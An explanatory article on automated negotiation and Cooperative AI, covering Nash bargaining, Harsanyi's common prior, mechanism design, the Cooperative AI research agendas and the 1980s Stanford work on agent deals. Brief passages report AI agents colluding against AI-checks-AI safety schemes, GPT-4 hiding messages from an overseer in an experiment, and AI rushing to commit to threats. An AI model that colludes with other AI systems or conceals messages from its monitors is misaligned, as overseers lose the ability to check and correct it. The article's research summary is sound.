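# Cooperative AI and automated negotiation: reaching agreement without knowing the other side's goals

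## What the agents share, what they hide, and what counts as a good agreement

Automated negotiation is a branch of computer science that studies how software agents with different interests reach agreements. Each agent acts for a person or company, called its principal. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, defines the activity as an attempt by self-interested agents to find an agreement at least as good for all of them as no agreement. He lists Wi-Fi channel assignment, supply chains and vehicle routing among its recent uses. Cooperative AI is a wider research programme on how AI agents can find and keep arrangements that benefit each of them. Both fields take many of their concepts from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

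Suppose two such agents share an environment. Both know its current state, the actions each can take, the effects of those actions, and the rules for dealing with each other. Each agent knows what its own principal wants but little about what the other's principal wants, so the goals are private information. What can the two agree on, and how much of the possible gain do they lose because of what they don't know? Asking about the other side's goals is of limited help, because an agent can often get a better deal by giving a false answer.

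### What one agent may not know about another

A negotiator can be ignorant about the other side in several ways, and a method that handles one kind of ignorance can be useless for another. Mohammad's running example is a procurement manager who bargains with a supplier over quantity, price and delivery date. She can assume that the supplier likes high prices, but she may not know whether it would rather ship a large order late or a small one early. In that case she does not know its goals, meaning how it ranks the possible outcomes.

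Even if she knows the supplier's whole ranking of outcomes, she may not know how much it values one over another, for instance whether an early delivery date would be a nuisance or a disaster. Game theorists express this strength of preference as utility, a number representing how much an agent values an outcome. A footnote in Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) points out that everyone may know that a player prefers more money to less, but not how much risk he would take to get more.

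How the other side reasons is separate from what it wants. The manager might know from earlier dealings that the supplier hardly moves from its first offer. Two programs with identical utilities can behave very differently if one searches through thousands of possible contracts and the other follows a fixed schedule of concessions.

Finally, the other side may follow a different principle of fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, imagine two companies that train negotiating systems separately and then have them negotiate with each other. One system might aim for the largest combined reward, the other for the best result for whichever side does worse. The agents in their experiments have full information about each other's rewards and can still fail to cooperate, so complete knowledge of goals and values does not settle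 what counts as fair.

### One harvester, five deals

Two neighbouring farms, North and South, can rent a combine harvester for six days and split the rent. Each farm has its own agent to bargain for it. Both agents know the calendar, the rent, the weather forecast and how much the harvester can cut in a day. If they fail to agree, each farm hires a contractor at a higher price. The utilities below are invented, and the last two columns show the same deals after South's preferences change.

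| Deal | Utility to North | Utility to South | Product of gains | Utility to South, changed | Product of gains, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 | 3 | | 3 | |
| A: North six days, South none | 9 | 2 | South refuses | 2 | South refuses |
| B: North four days, then South two | 8 | 5 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 9 | 6 × 6 = 36 |
| C: North three days, then South three | 6 | 7 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 11 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
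| D: three days each, alternating | 5 | 6 | worse than C for both | 10 | worse than C for both |
| E: North one day, then South five | 3 | 10 | 1 × 7 = 7 | 12 | 1 × 9 = 9 |

The row without a deal gives the disagreement point, 2 for North and 3 for South. A deal is individually rational if every agent gets at least its disagreement utility. Deal A fails, because South would pay half the rent, get no use of the machine and need the contractor anyway. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal is better for one agent without being worse for the other. D fails here, since the farms would haul the machine back and forth every evening and C is better for both. (A happens to be Pareto-optimal, because nothing else gives North as much as 9. The word is no great compliment on its own.)

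The farms' interests conflict over the three remaining deals, B, C and E. One way to choose is to multiply the two agents' gains over the disagreement point, which gives the Nash product, and pick the deal where it is largest. That deal is called the Nash bargaining solution. Here it is C, with a Nash product of 16.

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) derives the rule of maximizing the product of the agents' gains from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. No available outcome may be better for both agents than the chosen one. If the situation is symmetric between them, they gain equally. If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same. Utility numbers also have no natural unit, so multiplying either agent's gains by a positive constant should not change the choice.

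The proof uses that freedom. Rescale the gains until the outcome with the largest product sits at (1, 1). Nash let the agents toss coins between outcomes, so every mixture of two available outcomes is available as well. It follows that no outcome can have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The whole set of outcomes therefore fits inside a square that treats the two agents alike and has one side along the line where the gains sum to 2. Within that square, symmetry and efficiency leave (1, 1) as the only candidate. Shrink the square back to the outcomes that really exist, and (1, 1) is still among them, so it remains the solution. (Coin tosses change nothing for the harvester with South's original utilities: the gains from B, C and E each add up to 8, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they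 are equal.)

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, for a gain of 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack. They can find this trade because Nash assumed that each has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Without that assumption, the arithmetic is just as easy, but nobody has all the numbers needed to do it.

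In the farm example, suppose South's owner mostly cared about one early order, which two days of harvesting would fill. South would still rank the deals in the same order (E, C, D, B, no deal, A), and the machine, calendar and rent would be unchanged, but B would now have the largest Nash product. An agent that knew the whole shared environment and South's complete ranking would therefore still not know which deal to propose. The two cases differ in the risks South would take. With the original utilities, it would give up B for a gamble between E and no deal if the chance of getting E were above 2 in 7, but with the changed ones that chance would have to be above 2 in 3.

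South can also exploit North's ignorance. Suppose a computer collects both agents' utilities and announces the deal with the largest Nash product, and South cares mainly about the early order. If South reports its utilities truthfully, it gets B, which is worth 9 to it. If it reports the other set instead, it gets C, which is worth 11 to it, and North's utility drops from 8 to 6.

A protocol is the public set of rules for a negotiation, or in Mohammad's words "who can do what when". In the most common protocol, haggling, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. A strategy is an agent's private way of acting within those rules, such as reporting its true utilities or shading them. A mechanism is a protocol together with its rule for turning messages into outcomes, and it is incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting its private information. The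 computer in the example does not meet this condition. Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits it with opening mechanism design, the study of such rules, to a wide range of applications. Incentive compatibility tends to involve a trade-off, though. Economists have shown that when a buyer and a seller are unsure whether they have anything to gain from trading, some worthwhile trades must generally fall through.

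A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and the utility each player gets from every combination of strategies. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player does better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose each farm's agent writes one deal on a slip of paper, and the deal takes effect only if the slips match. Both writing C is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone ends up with the contractor. Both writing B, both writing E and both writing D are also equilibria, even though D is wasteful.

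### Types, beliefs and the common prior

Harsanyi blamed game theory's slow progress with private information on an apparent infinite regress. North's best move depends on what it thinks South values, on what it thinks South thinks North values, and so on. One can write each layer as a probability distribution over the layer below, but the result is extremely cumbersome.

Players may not know which physical outcome their actions lead to, how much utility a player gets from an outcome, or which actions a player has available. Harsanyi first simplified the problem by showing that all three can be modeled as ignorance about utilities. For example, if North is unsure whether South has a truck that can move the harvester, the model includes moving it among South's actions either way, but assigns a very low utility to doing so without a truck. Agents that share an environment have less to be unsure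 about, since they already know the actions and the outcomes.

Harsanyi replaced the regress of beliefs about beliefs with an imaginary lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a type for each player, which covers everything the player privately knows, including its own utilities and its information about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all players know the lottery's probabilities, which he named the basic probability distribution and economists now usually call the common prior. From the prior and its own type, a player works out how likely each type of the other player is. Players' beliefs about each other's beliefs then follow from a single distribution. This turns a game of incomplete information, in which players do not fully know the rules or the payoffs, into one more like poker, in which players know the rules and the odds but cannot see each other's cards. In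 a Bayesian equilibrium of such a game, every type of every player does as well as it can, given its beliefs and the others' strategies.

Which deal North writes on its slip of paper depends on its prior about South's goals. Suppose South either wants every day it can get (the original utilities) or has the early order. North guesses that each type writes the deal with the largest Nash product, which is C for the first type and B for the second. If North gives the first type a probability of p, then writing C is worth 6p + 2(1 − p) to North and writing B is worth 2p + 8(1 − p), so North writes C when p is above 0.6.

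South wants above all to match North's slip, since both types of South prefer either B or C to the contractor. So South has to predict what North will write, and it needs p to do that. If both agents know that p is 0.7, both write C and the farms have a deal. But if South believes that North works with 0.5, it writes B while North writes C, and each farm pays for a contractor. The deal fails because the agents don't share an estimate of how likely each type of South is, even though they both know the fields, the machine and the rent.

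The common prior is a strong form of shared knowledge. Harsanyi described the lottery as the situation seen by an outside observer who has all the information the players share and none that is private to any of them. The agents may not know each other's goals, but they must agree on the odds of every possible goal and know that they agree. That seems a lot to expect of two programs from different companies with different training data. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept personal utilities but are so reluctant to accept personal probabilities. According to Stastny and colleagues, good sense alone may not settle which beliefs a reasonable agent should act on.

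Harsanyi knew that his construction works only if the players' beliefs are consistent, meaning that one distribution could have produced them all, and he devoted a later part of the work to games in which they are not. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that equilibria exist in a wide class of such games under a condition on beliefs. Roughly, there must be one reference distribution under which the types and the unknown facts are independent of each other, and anything with probability zero under that distribution must also have probability zero for every player. This condition is much weaker than requiring the players to agree on the odds. However, the result only shows that equilibria exist, so two agents that have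 never met still need some way to arrive at the same one.

A good agreement also has to be defined differently, because the best deal now depends on types that nobody can observe directly. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, used three axioms to generalise Nash's solution to this setting and tied it to incentive-compatible mechanisms. According to Mohammad, most recent work on automated negotiation instead assumes either that an agent knows only its own preferences or that it knows everybody's, although in most realistic situations agents know something about their partners but not everything.

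### Coordination, bargaining and social dilemmas

Hidden goals matter more in some games than in others. A pure coordination problem has several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the players do not care which one they reach. For example, when a phone call drops, one person has to ring back and the other has to wait, but it does not matter who does which. Once both players know they are in such a game, neither has a reason to lie about what it wants.

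A bargaining problem also has several Pareto-optimal equilibria, but the players' preferences over them conflict. Two friends renting a flat with one large bedroom and one small one both prefer sharing it to living alone, but each wants the large room. Either friend can gain by claiming to need the space badly, which is why private goals do the most damage in this kind of game. The harvester example is also a bargaining problem.

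In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, though all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Once the friends have moved in, each is better off leaving the washing-up to the other, but both prefer a clean kitchen to a filthy one. Stastny and colleagues point out that in the dilemmas researchers usually study, it is obvious what cooperating means, so the players need not argue about which arrangement to aim for. Their difficulty is sticking to it. A situation can be both a bargaining problem and a social dilemma. If North can keep the harvester for a fourth day after agreeing to three, the farms face a social dilemma by Wednesday as well as the bargaining problem they had on Sunday evening.

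## The Cooperative AI research agenda

AI researchers won many of their most famous victories in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker. One side's gain in these games is always the other's loss, so neither bargaining problems nor social dilemmas arise. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper written for a workshop in December 2020, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argued that the field should now pay more attention to situations in which both sides can gain. Most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

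Dafoe and colleagues defined Cooperative AI broadly, to include AI research that helps people as well as machines improve their joint welfare. Cooperative AI takes each agent's basic preferences as given. Alignment is the separate problem of giving an AI system the goals its principal intended, such as making the agent that bargains for the North farm want what North's owner wants. Dafoe and colleagues call this "vertical" coordination. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" coordination between several principals whose preferences all count, which can fail even when both agents are perfectly aligned, leaving their farms without a harvester.

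In their account, opportunities to cooperate differ along four dimensions. The first is how far the agents' interests coincide. Two players who have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes can face 144 distinct games, and they have at least some interest in common in the overwhelming majority of them. The second is who the agents are. Self-driving cars that performed well among themselves, for example, have struggled with human drivers who inch forward at junctions. The third is whether researchers help one agent do well, such as by coaching South's negotiator, or take the view of a planner who cares about everybody, such as by designing the rules for both farms. The fourth is the scope of the field and its relation to neighbouring fields.

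### Four ways to deal with hidden goals

Most of the proposal is about four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding means predicting what other agents will do and knowing the reasons, including their preferences. Suppose two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Row mainly wants company. Row gets 1 if they choose the same problem, 0 for working on D alone and −0.1 for working on C alone. Column gets 1 for working on C with Row, 0.5 for working on C alone and 0 for working on D, so Column chooses C whatever Row does. If Row knows this, Row also chooses C and both get 1. But if Row doesn't know this and thinks the chance that Column will choose C is below about 52%, Row expects to do better by choosing D. Row then gets 0 and Column gets 0.5.

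This is an easy case, since Column would willingly tell Row the truth. South's agent has reasons to hide what it wants, so North would have to infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, but they usually assume that the agent does not know or care that anyone is watching, which is generally untrue of a negotiator.

Row and Column could solve their problem by communicating, but communication becomes less useful as interests diverge. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One can announce that she will drive straight on, and the other can pretend not to have heard. Dafoe and colleagues point to costly signals as a partial remedy. A good grade in a demanding course is credible evidence of aptitude because it is hard to get without aptitude. For a negotiator, the equivalent is an action that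 an agent with different goals would not find worth taking.

Commitment can reduce the need to know the other side's goals. In one of the paper's examples, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind him. He would let them pass if he could be sure that none of them would take the space, but he can't tell which drivers want it. If they could all commit to not taking it, he could let them pass without knowing who wants it.

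Commitments can also be conditional. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dafoe and colleagues use, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 1.5 while the cooperator gets −0.5. If Row binds itself to cooperate exactly when Column cooperates, Column gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Row can no longer end up with −0.5, even if it has misjudged what Column wants. Similarly, some US states have promised their presidential electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same.

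Institutions are the norms, rules and authorities that shape what agents do, and some of them give agents a reason to reveal their goals. One of the paper's examples is the median mechanism. Suppose three flatmates want the thermostat at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. Each writes down a number, and they set the thermostat to the middle one, 20. The flatmate who wants 18 gains nothing by writing 15, since the middle number stays at 20, and writing anything above 20 would only make the room warmer. The median mechanism doesn't help the farms, because there are only two of them and each wants the harvester for as long as possible. If agents can put a price on every outcome and make payments, a family of rules called Groves mechanisms can also give them a reason to be honest.

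### How agreements fail

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda written earlier in 2020 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, addresses some of the same problems with much higher stakes. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton worries that the losses from failed bargaining will grow with the power of the bargainers. He has in mind wars, extortion and threats that are carried out.

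He starts from a puzzle in political science about why rational states fight costly wars instead of agreeing on the likely result. James Fearon gave three possible reasons in 1995: the states cannot trust each other to keep an agreement, they have private information about their strength and incentives to misrepresent it, or they are fighting over something they cannot divide.

Clifton largely sets aside the last of these with an example adapted from Robert Powell. Using invented numbers, suppose a territory is worth 10 to each of two countries, each would lose 3 by fighting a war, and one has a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 6 − 3 = 3 to the stronger country and 4 − 3 = 1 to the weaker one. If they both trust a war simulator, they can instead run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. Before the run, this agreement is worth 6 to the stronger country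 and 4 to the weaker one.

That only works if they agree on the 60%. Suppose instead that each has secret weapons and believes its own chance of winning is 85%. Each expects 8.5 − 3 = 5.5 from a war, and no division of a territory worth 10 gives both that much. An accurate simulator would need information about the weapons, which neither country wants to reveal.

Commitment can also make things worse. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have a reason to do it first. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might similarly rush to commit to carrying out threats. An agent that rushed would also commit before learning much about what the other side wants.

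Agents can reach a terrible result even without private information. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows this with the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and people care only about the quality of the whole. Each agent's utility is that overall quality, plus 4 if its own part is the worse one or 2 if the parts are equally good.

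| Quality both agents choose | Utility to each | Utility to an agent that goes one level lower | Utility to the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | cannot go lower | |

An agent that undercuts the other by one level loses 1 in quality but raises its bonus from 2 to 4, so undercutting always leaves it better off. If the two choose different qualities, the agent with the higher quality can also do better by changing its choice. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Each agent then gets 2 instead of 9, and the people using the service get nothing.

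Neither agent is hostile to those people. Each agent's utility is always within 4 of the quality of the service, and if the scale ran to 7,000 with the same bonus, that difference would hardly be noticeable at the top. The equilibrium would still be 0. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, typical learning algorithms that consider only their own agent's reward would reach this equilibrium. Better information about the other agent's goals would not help, because each agent already knows them.

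So the remedies they discuss change the game. Agents can meet repeatedly, or give up options in small steps that the other side can verify. Software agents can also let the other side read their code, which people can't do. Consider a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies whatever the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain, and every level above copies that move, so both programs always cooperate. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 4. A program that always defects would therefore average 1.03 against this one.

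A program that reads its opponent's code can find out what the opponent will do without knowing its goals. This approach seems promising for agents with private goals, although their principals would have to be willing to reveal the code. It leaves several possible equilibria, and Conitzer and Oesterheld call the choice among them "an important and understudied topic".

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of failure, including miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. In one experiment, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, to pull over to the right for ambulances, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

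In the Cooperative AI research agenda, "conflict" means any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal among agents whose goals partly differ. This includes both wars and the wasteful deal D in the harvester example. "Collusion" means cooperation where people want competition, such as when firms fix prices together.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about bargaining with private information. An agent that does not know how much the other side values a deal has to weigh the benefit of demanding more against the risk of refusal, and sometimes the two sides' demands are incompatible. This problem comes from the agents' incentives, so general progress in AI may not fix it. Greater capability would help North guess South's goals, but it would also help South hide them.

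Conditional disclosure may help agents with private information reach agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that new efficient equilibria can appear if agents can reveal this information with a guarantee that doing so will not leave them worse off. Programs might be able to give such guarantees more easily than people because other programs can inspect their code.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

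The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, now funds and organises research in the field. It started with a $15 million grant from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, according to the EA Forum's wiki page *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The people behind the agendas overlap a good deal. Hammond is the foundation's research director. The foundation has announced that Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the 2020 proposal, has joined its board. Its list of grants includes $500,000 for Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University for 2021 to 2025. Agreement among the four agendas is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected groups would be.

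In the foundation's 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues recommended testing AI systems together instead of in isolation, developing secure protocols for interactions between agents, and learning from fields such as financial regulation. An undated call for proposals, reproduced on the listings site Granted AI, gives high priority to research on agents' capabilities and tendencies that matter for cooperation.

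In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation opened a fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British government's research funding agency ARIA. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to $1 million in four areas: realistic test environments such as virtual marketplaces, the behaviour of large networks of agents, protocols for identity, reputation and commitment, and ways to oversee agents already in use. The awards are due in autumn 2026. None of the four areas is devoted to bargaining over private goals, but the work on marketplaces and commitment protocols is relevant to it.

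The foundation also supports doctoral students. It chose 14 fellows for 2026 from 240 applications, 35% more than the year before, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026). One of the fellows will study how agents coordinate covertly.

### Cartels and threats

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that people can use the same capabilities to exclude, cheat or threaten others. Cryptocurrencies and the reputation systems of darkweb markets help criminals to cooperate. Firms that fix prices cooperate at their customers' expense. Commitment makes threats credible as well as promises. An agent can also use knowledge of another's goals either to find a trade or to extract concessions. If South learns how badly North needs the first four days, it can offer them in exchange for something else, or it can refuse to sign until North pays more of the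 rent.

It is also hard to develop the good skills without the bad ones. Contracts help people cooperate partly because somebody can punish a breach, and competition between groups is probably one of the main reasons cooperation within them improved.

Dafoe and colleagues respond with the hypothesis that large and widely distributed increases in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. They give three arguments. First, cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while the harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard stay about evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Third, over the history of life and of human societies, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

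The first argument is little help in judging any particular case, since a cartel also benefits its members by definition. The second depends on the capabilities being "widely distributed". If one company's negotiating agent becomes much better at making threats and its customers' agents do not, nothing offsets the company's advantage. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the balance depends on the social context and leave open when restrictions on cooperation would be worthwhile.

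There is already some evidence of harm from collusion. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which adoption raised margins by 9% in non-monopoly markets and by 28% in markets with two competitors. They add that several AI safety proposals rely on one AI system to check another, which would not work if the two colluded. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

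Dafoe and colleagues also suggest looking for skills that favour cooperation over coercion. An agent can ignore a channel for cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, if it doesn't benefit from listening. A contract takes effect only if all the parties consent, whereas one party can make a threat alone. This seems a more useful reply than the general hypothesis, because researchers can check it one capability at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since given Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop measures of coercive capabilities in AI systems.

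### A new field or a new name?

Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how several programs interact, had been working on negotiation, auctions, trust and norms for decades. Dafoe and colleagues cite a great deal of this work. They also credit Sarit Kraus with arguing in 1997, much as they do, that the field should study agents with partly conflicting interests as well as teams with a common goal, and draw on other disciplines to do so.

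"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" describes a research field as a bet on which conversations will be productive. In this case, the bet is that AI researchers, economists, political scientists and biologists would learn more from each other if they had a common vocabulary and an explicit goal. The name "Cooperative AI" also states the purpose of the research, whereas "multi-agent AI" names only a technical subject.

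Their citation figures support a narrower claim, that machine learning in particular leaned towards games of pure conflict. Using keywords, they estimated how often papers that cite multi-agent research cite work on purely conflicting interests. The share was around 10 to 15% for papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning, but only 2% for economics and 4% for other multi-agent papers. The older multi-agent community leaned this way much less, and its members had been writing programs that negotiate long before the name "Cooperative AI" appeared.

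## Reasoning about a stranger without a common goal: work of the 1980s

In the early 1980s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence built systems in which several programs worked on a problem together, trading data and taking on each other's tasks. The programs all served the same goal, so nobody had to explain why one would help another. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, called this the benevolent agent assumption and complained that virtually everyone in the field made it.

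The assumption is reasonable if one company owns all the programs. It is no use to the two farms, whose agents serve different owners. Rosenschein and Genesereth had in mind automated secretaries that arrange a meeting while each looks after its own boss's diary, and self-driving military vehicles from two NATO allies. Even enemy vehicles might both prefer to avoid a fight for the time being. (DARPA, the American military's research agency, supported the work, which may explain the vehicles.)

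Their group at Stanford first studied agents that could dictate each other's actions, then agents with identical goals but different information, and finally agents whose goals might conflict. The group's final report to the US Navy's research office, *Intelligent Agents Project* (1985), claims that such conflicts "had gone nearly untreated" in AI until then. In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein later described his own 1985 paper as the first AI research to analyze interactions between agents with game theory.

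Game theory supplied the payoff matrix, a table of what each player gets from every combination of moves, but it also came with strong assumptions. Standard treatments assume that each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player also knows how the other values the outcomes. Two programs from different makers may have none of this information.

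Rosenschein and Genesereth objected that game theorists had not spelled out what they meant by rationality or what players had to know about each other. In one well-known catalogue of games, common sense was the only reason given for the rule that if a game has a single Pareto-optimal equilibrium, players will choose it. A programmer has to specify the reasoning that leads an agent to that choice. The Stanford group wanted to state each assumption separately and prove what an agent could conclude from it.

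### Two agents that cannot talk

*Cooperation Without Communication* (1986), by Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein, began as a Stanford report in 1984. It studies agents that see the same payoff matrix but cannot exchange messages. The conclusions an agent can draw depend on what it assumes about the other agent.

Suppose Row gets 0 or 1 from move A, depending on what Column does, and 2 or 3 from move B. Row should play B even if Column is malicious and can guess Row's move, because the worst result of B is better than the best result of A. Row doesn't need to know Column's goals or whether Column is rational.

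The next game, from "Deals Among Rational Agents", is harder. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Row plays B | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

Row's worst result from A is 2 and its best from B is 3, so the earlier argument fails. If Column could respond to A with B and to B with A, Row would do better by playing B. Row therefore has to assume that Column's move does not depend on its own. Then A dominates B, meaning that A is better whatever Column plays, by 4 to 3 if Column plays A and by 2 to 0 if Column plays B.

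Column has no such move. It does better with B if Row plays A, and with A if Row plays B. But if Column knows Row's payoffs and assumes that Row is rational, it can work out that Row will play A, so it plays B and both get 2. This is the first step that requires an agent to know what the other side wants.

Dominance reasoning can fail even when the agents want exactly the same thing. In this game, both agents get the number shown:

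| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 7 | 4 |
| Row plays B | 5 | 6 |

Both agents should obviously play A. However, A is the better move only if the other agent also plays it, and assuming that the other agent is rational doesn't establish that it will. The Stanford group therefore tried a stronger assumption, that the other agent will respond rationally to any move. Column's best response to A is then A, which gives both agents 7, and its best response to B is B, which gives both 6. So Row plays A, and Column chooses A by the same reasoning. This assumption is odd for agents that choose simultaneously, since Column can't respond to a move it hasn't seen.

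"Cooperation Without Communication" takes another approach by assuming that both agents reason alike. It extends the definition of rationality from individual actions to decision procedures. An agent can ask which rule for choosing moves would do best if both agents followed it, rather than which move is best. In the game above, both agents get 7 under a rule that picks A and 6 under a rule that picks B.

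The same assumption gives a much more controversial answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting dominates, because it earns an agent 1 more whatever the other agent does. But if both agents are certain to make the same choice, they can only end up with 3 each or 1 each, so they should cooperate. A recent essay, *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues similarly that the players know it is impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects.

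Critics object that two agents can both be rational without being copies of each other. They may have different goals or use different algorithms, and a payoff matrix contains no information about how the other agent makes decisions. Some critics would defect even against an exact copy. They argue that Row's choice does not cause Column's, so Row gets 1 more by defecting whatever Column does. This dominance reasoning treats the other agent's move as independent of one's own, which is inconsistent with the assumption, used in the argument for cooperating, that the two moves are certain to match.

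For strangers, the doubts about similarity seem decisive unless the agents can check how similar they are, for example by reading each other's code. (More recently, researchers have tried telling language models that they are playing against a similar model.) An agent that doesn't know the other's payoffs also can't tell whether the game looks the same from the other side.

Reasoning alike can also prevent coordination. When a phone call drops, two people who think in exactly the same way will both ring back and get the engaged tone, or both wait. The Stanford group could not solve pure coordination problems like this one without some communication.

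### Promises and overlapping offers

"Deals Among Rational Agents" adds communication and binding promises. Each agent simultaneously submits an offer group, which is the set of joint moves it is willing to accept, and a fallback move. If exactly one joint move appears in every agent's offer group, it becomes the deal, and the agents have to carry it out. If several do, a fair arbiter picks one. If none does, the agents make their fallback moves.

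Rosenschein and Genesereth require that a rational agent willing to accept one payoff also accept any higher one. An offer group is therefore determined by a reservation value, and the agent only has to decide the lowest payoff it will accept.

They prove three results that narrow this decision. An agent can always safely include its favourite outcome, since at worst nobody matches it. It can leave out any other outcome that is no better for it than having no deal. And if the other agents are rational, it can leave out any outcome that is worse for everyone than some alternative.

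The second result depends on the other side's offers being fixed in advance. Rosenschein and Genesereth imagine a perverse opponent who will accept your favourite deal only if you also offer one that is bad for you. Against such an opponent, you might do better by making the bad offer.

In the game with payoffs from 0 to 5, both agents got 2 when they reasoned without communicating. They would both prefer the outcome in which Row plays B and Column plays A, which gives Row 3 and Column 5. Without a binding promise, Column can't safely play A, because Row could also play A and get 4, leaving Column with 1.

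With offer groups, Row and Column can agree on the outcome worth 3 to Row. Column offers only that outcome, because no other gives it more than the 2 it expects without a deal. Row would prefer the outcome worth 4, but it can work out that Column won't offer it. Row therefore loses nothing by also offering the outcome worth 3, and that becomes the deal.

Rosenschein and Genesereth solve the Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way. Each agent would like to be the lone defector but knows that the other will not agree to it, so it also offers mutual cooperation. This is the only outcome both agents offer. They write that with communication "there is no dilemma", but this claim overstates the effect of communication. If the agents could talk but were free to break their promises, each would still do better by defecting.

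The arbiter also makes the dropped phone call easy to resolve. Each person offers both sensible outcomes and the arbiter picks one, so they don't have to trust each other or think alike.

### When the offers do not overlap

The three results often leave an agent with several reasonable offer groups. In the paper's version of Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 5. A crash is the worst outcome for both.

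To choose between the offer groups, Rosenschein and Genesereth assume that the drivers are "similar bargainers", meaning that both have the same minimum acceptable payoff. If both insist on at least 3, their offers overlap only where both swerve, and each gets 3. If both accept as little as 2, their offers overlap on all three outcomes that avoid a crash. The arbiter then picks one at random, and each driver gets 3.33 on average, which is better.

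But if Row expects Column to accept a payoff of 2, Row can offer only the outcome in which Column swerves and Row drives on, which guarantees Row a payoff of 5. If Column reasons the same way, the offers don't overlap and there is no deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth noticed this problem themselves. Even when binding promises prevent agents from breaking a deal, the agents can still hold out for a better one.

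Assuming that the bargainers are similar also requires comparing their utilities, which the two researchers admit utility theory does not ordinarily allow. Multiplying all of Column's numbers by ten leaves its preferences unchanged. But if both drivers then insist on at least 5, Row offers only its favourite outcome, while Column accepts all three outcomes that avoid a crash, including Row's favourite. Row gets its way because of the units chosen for Column's preferences, whereas Nash's solution does not depend on those units.

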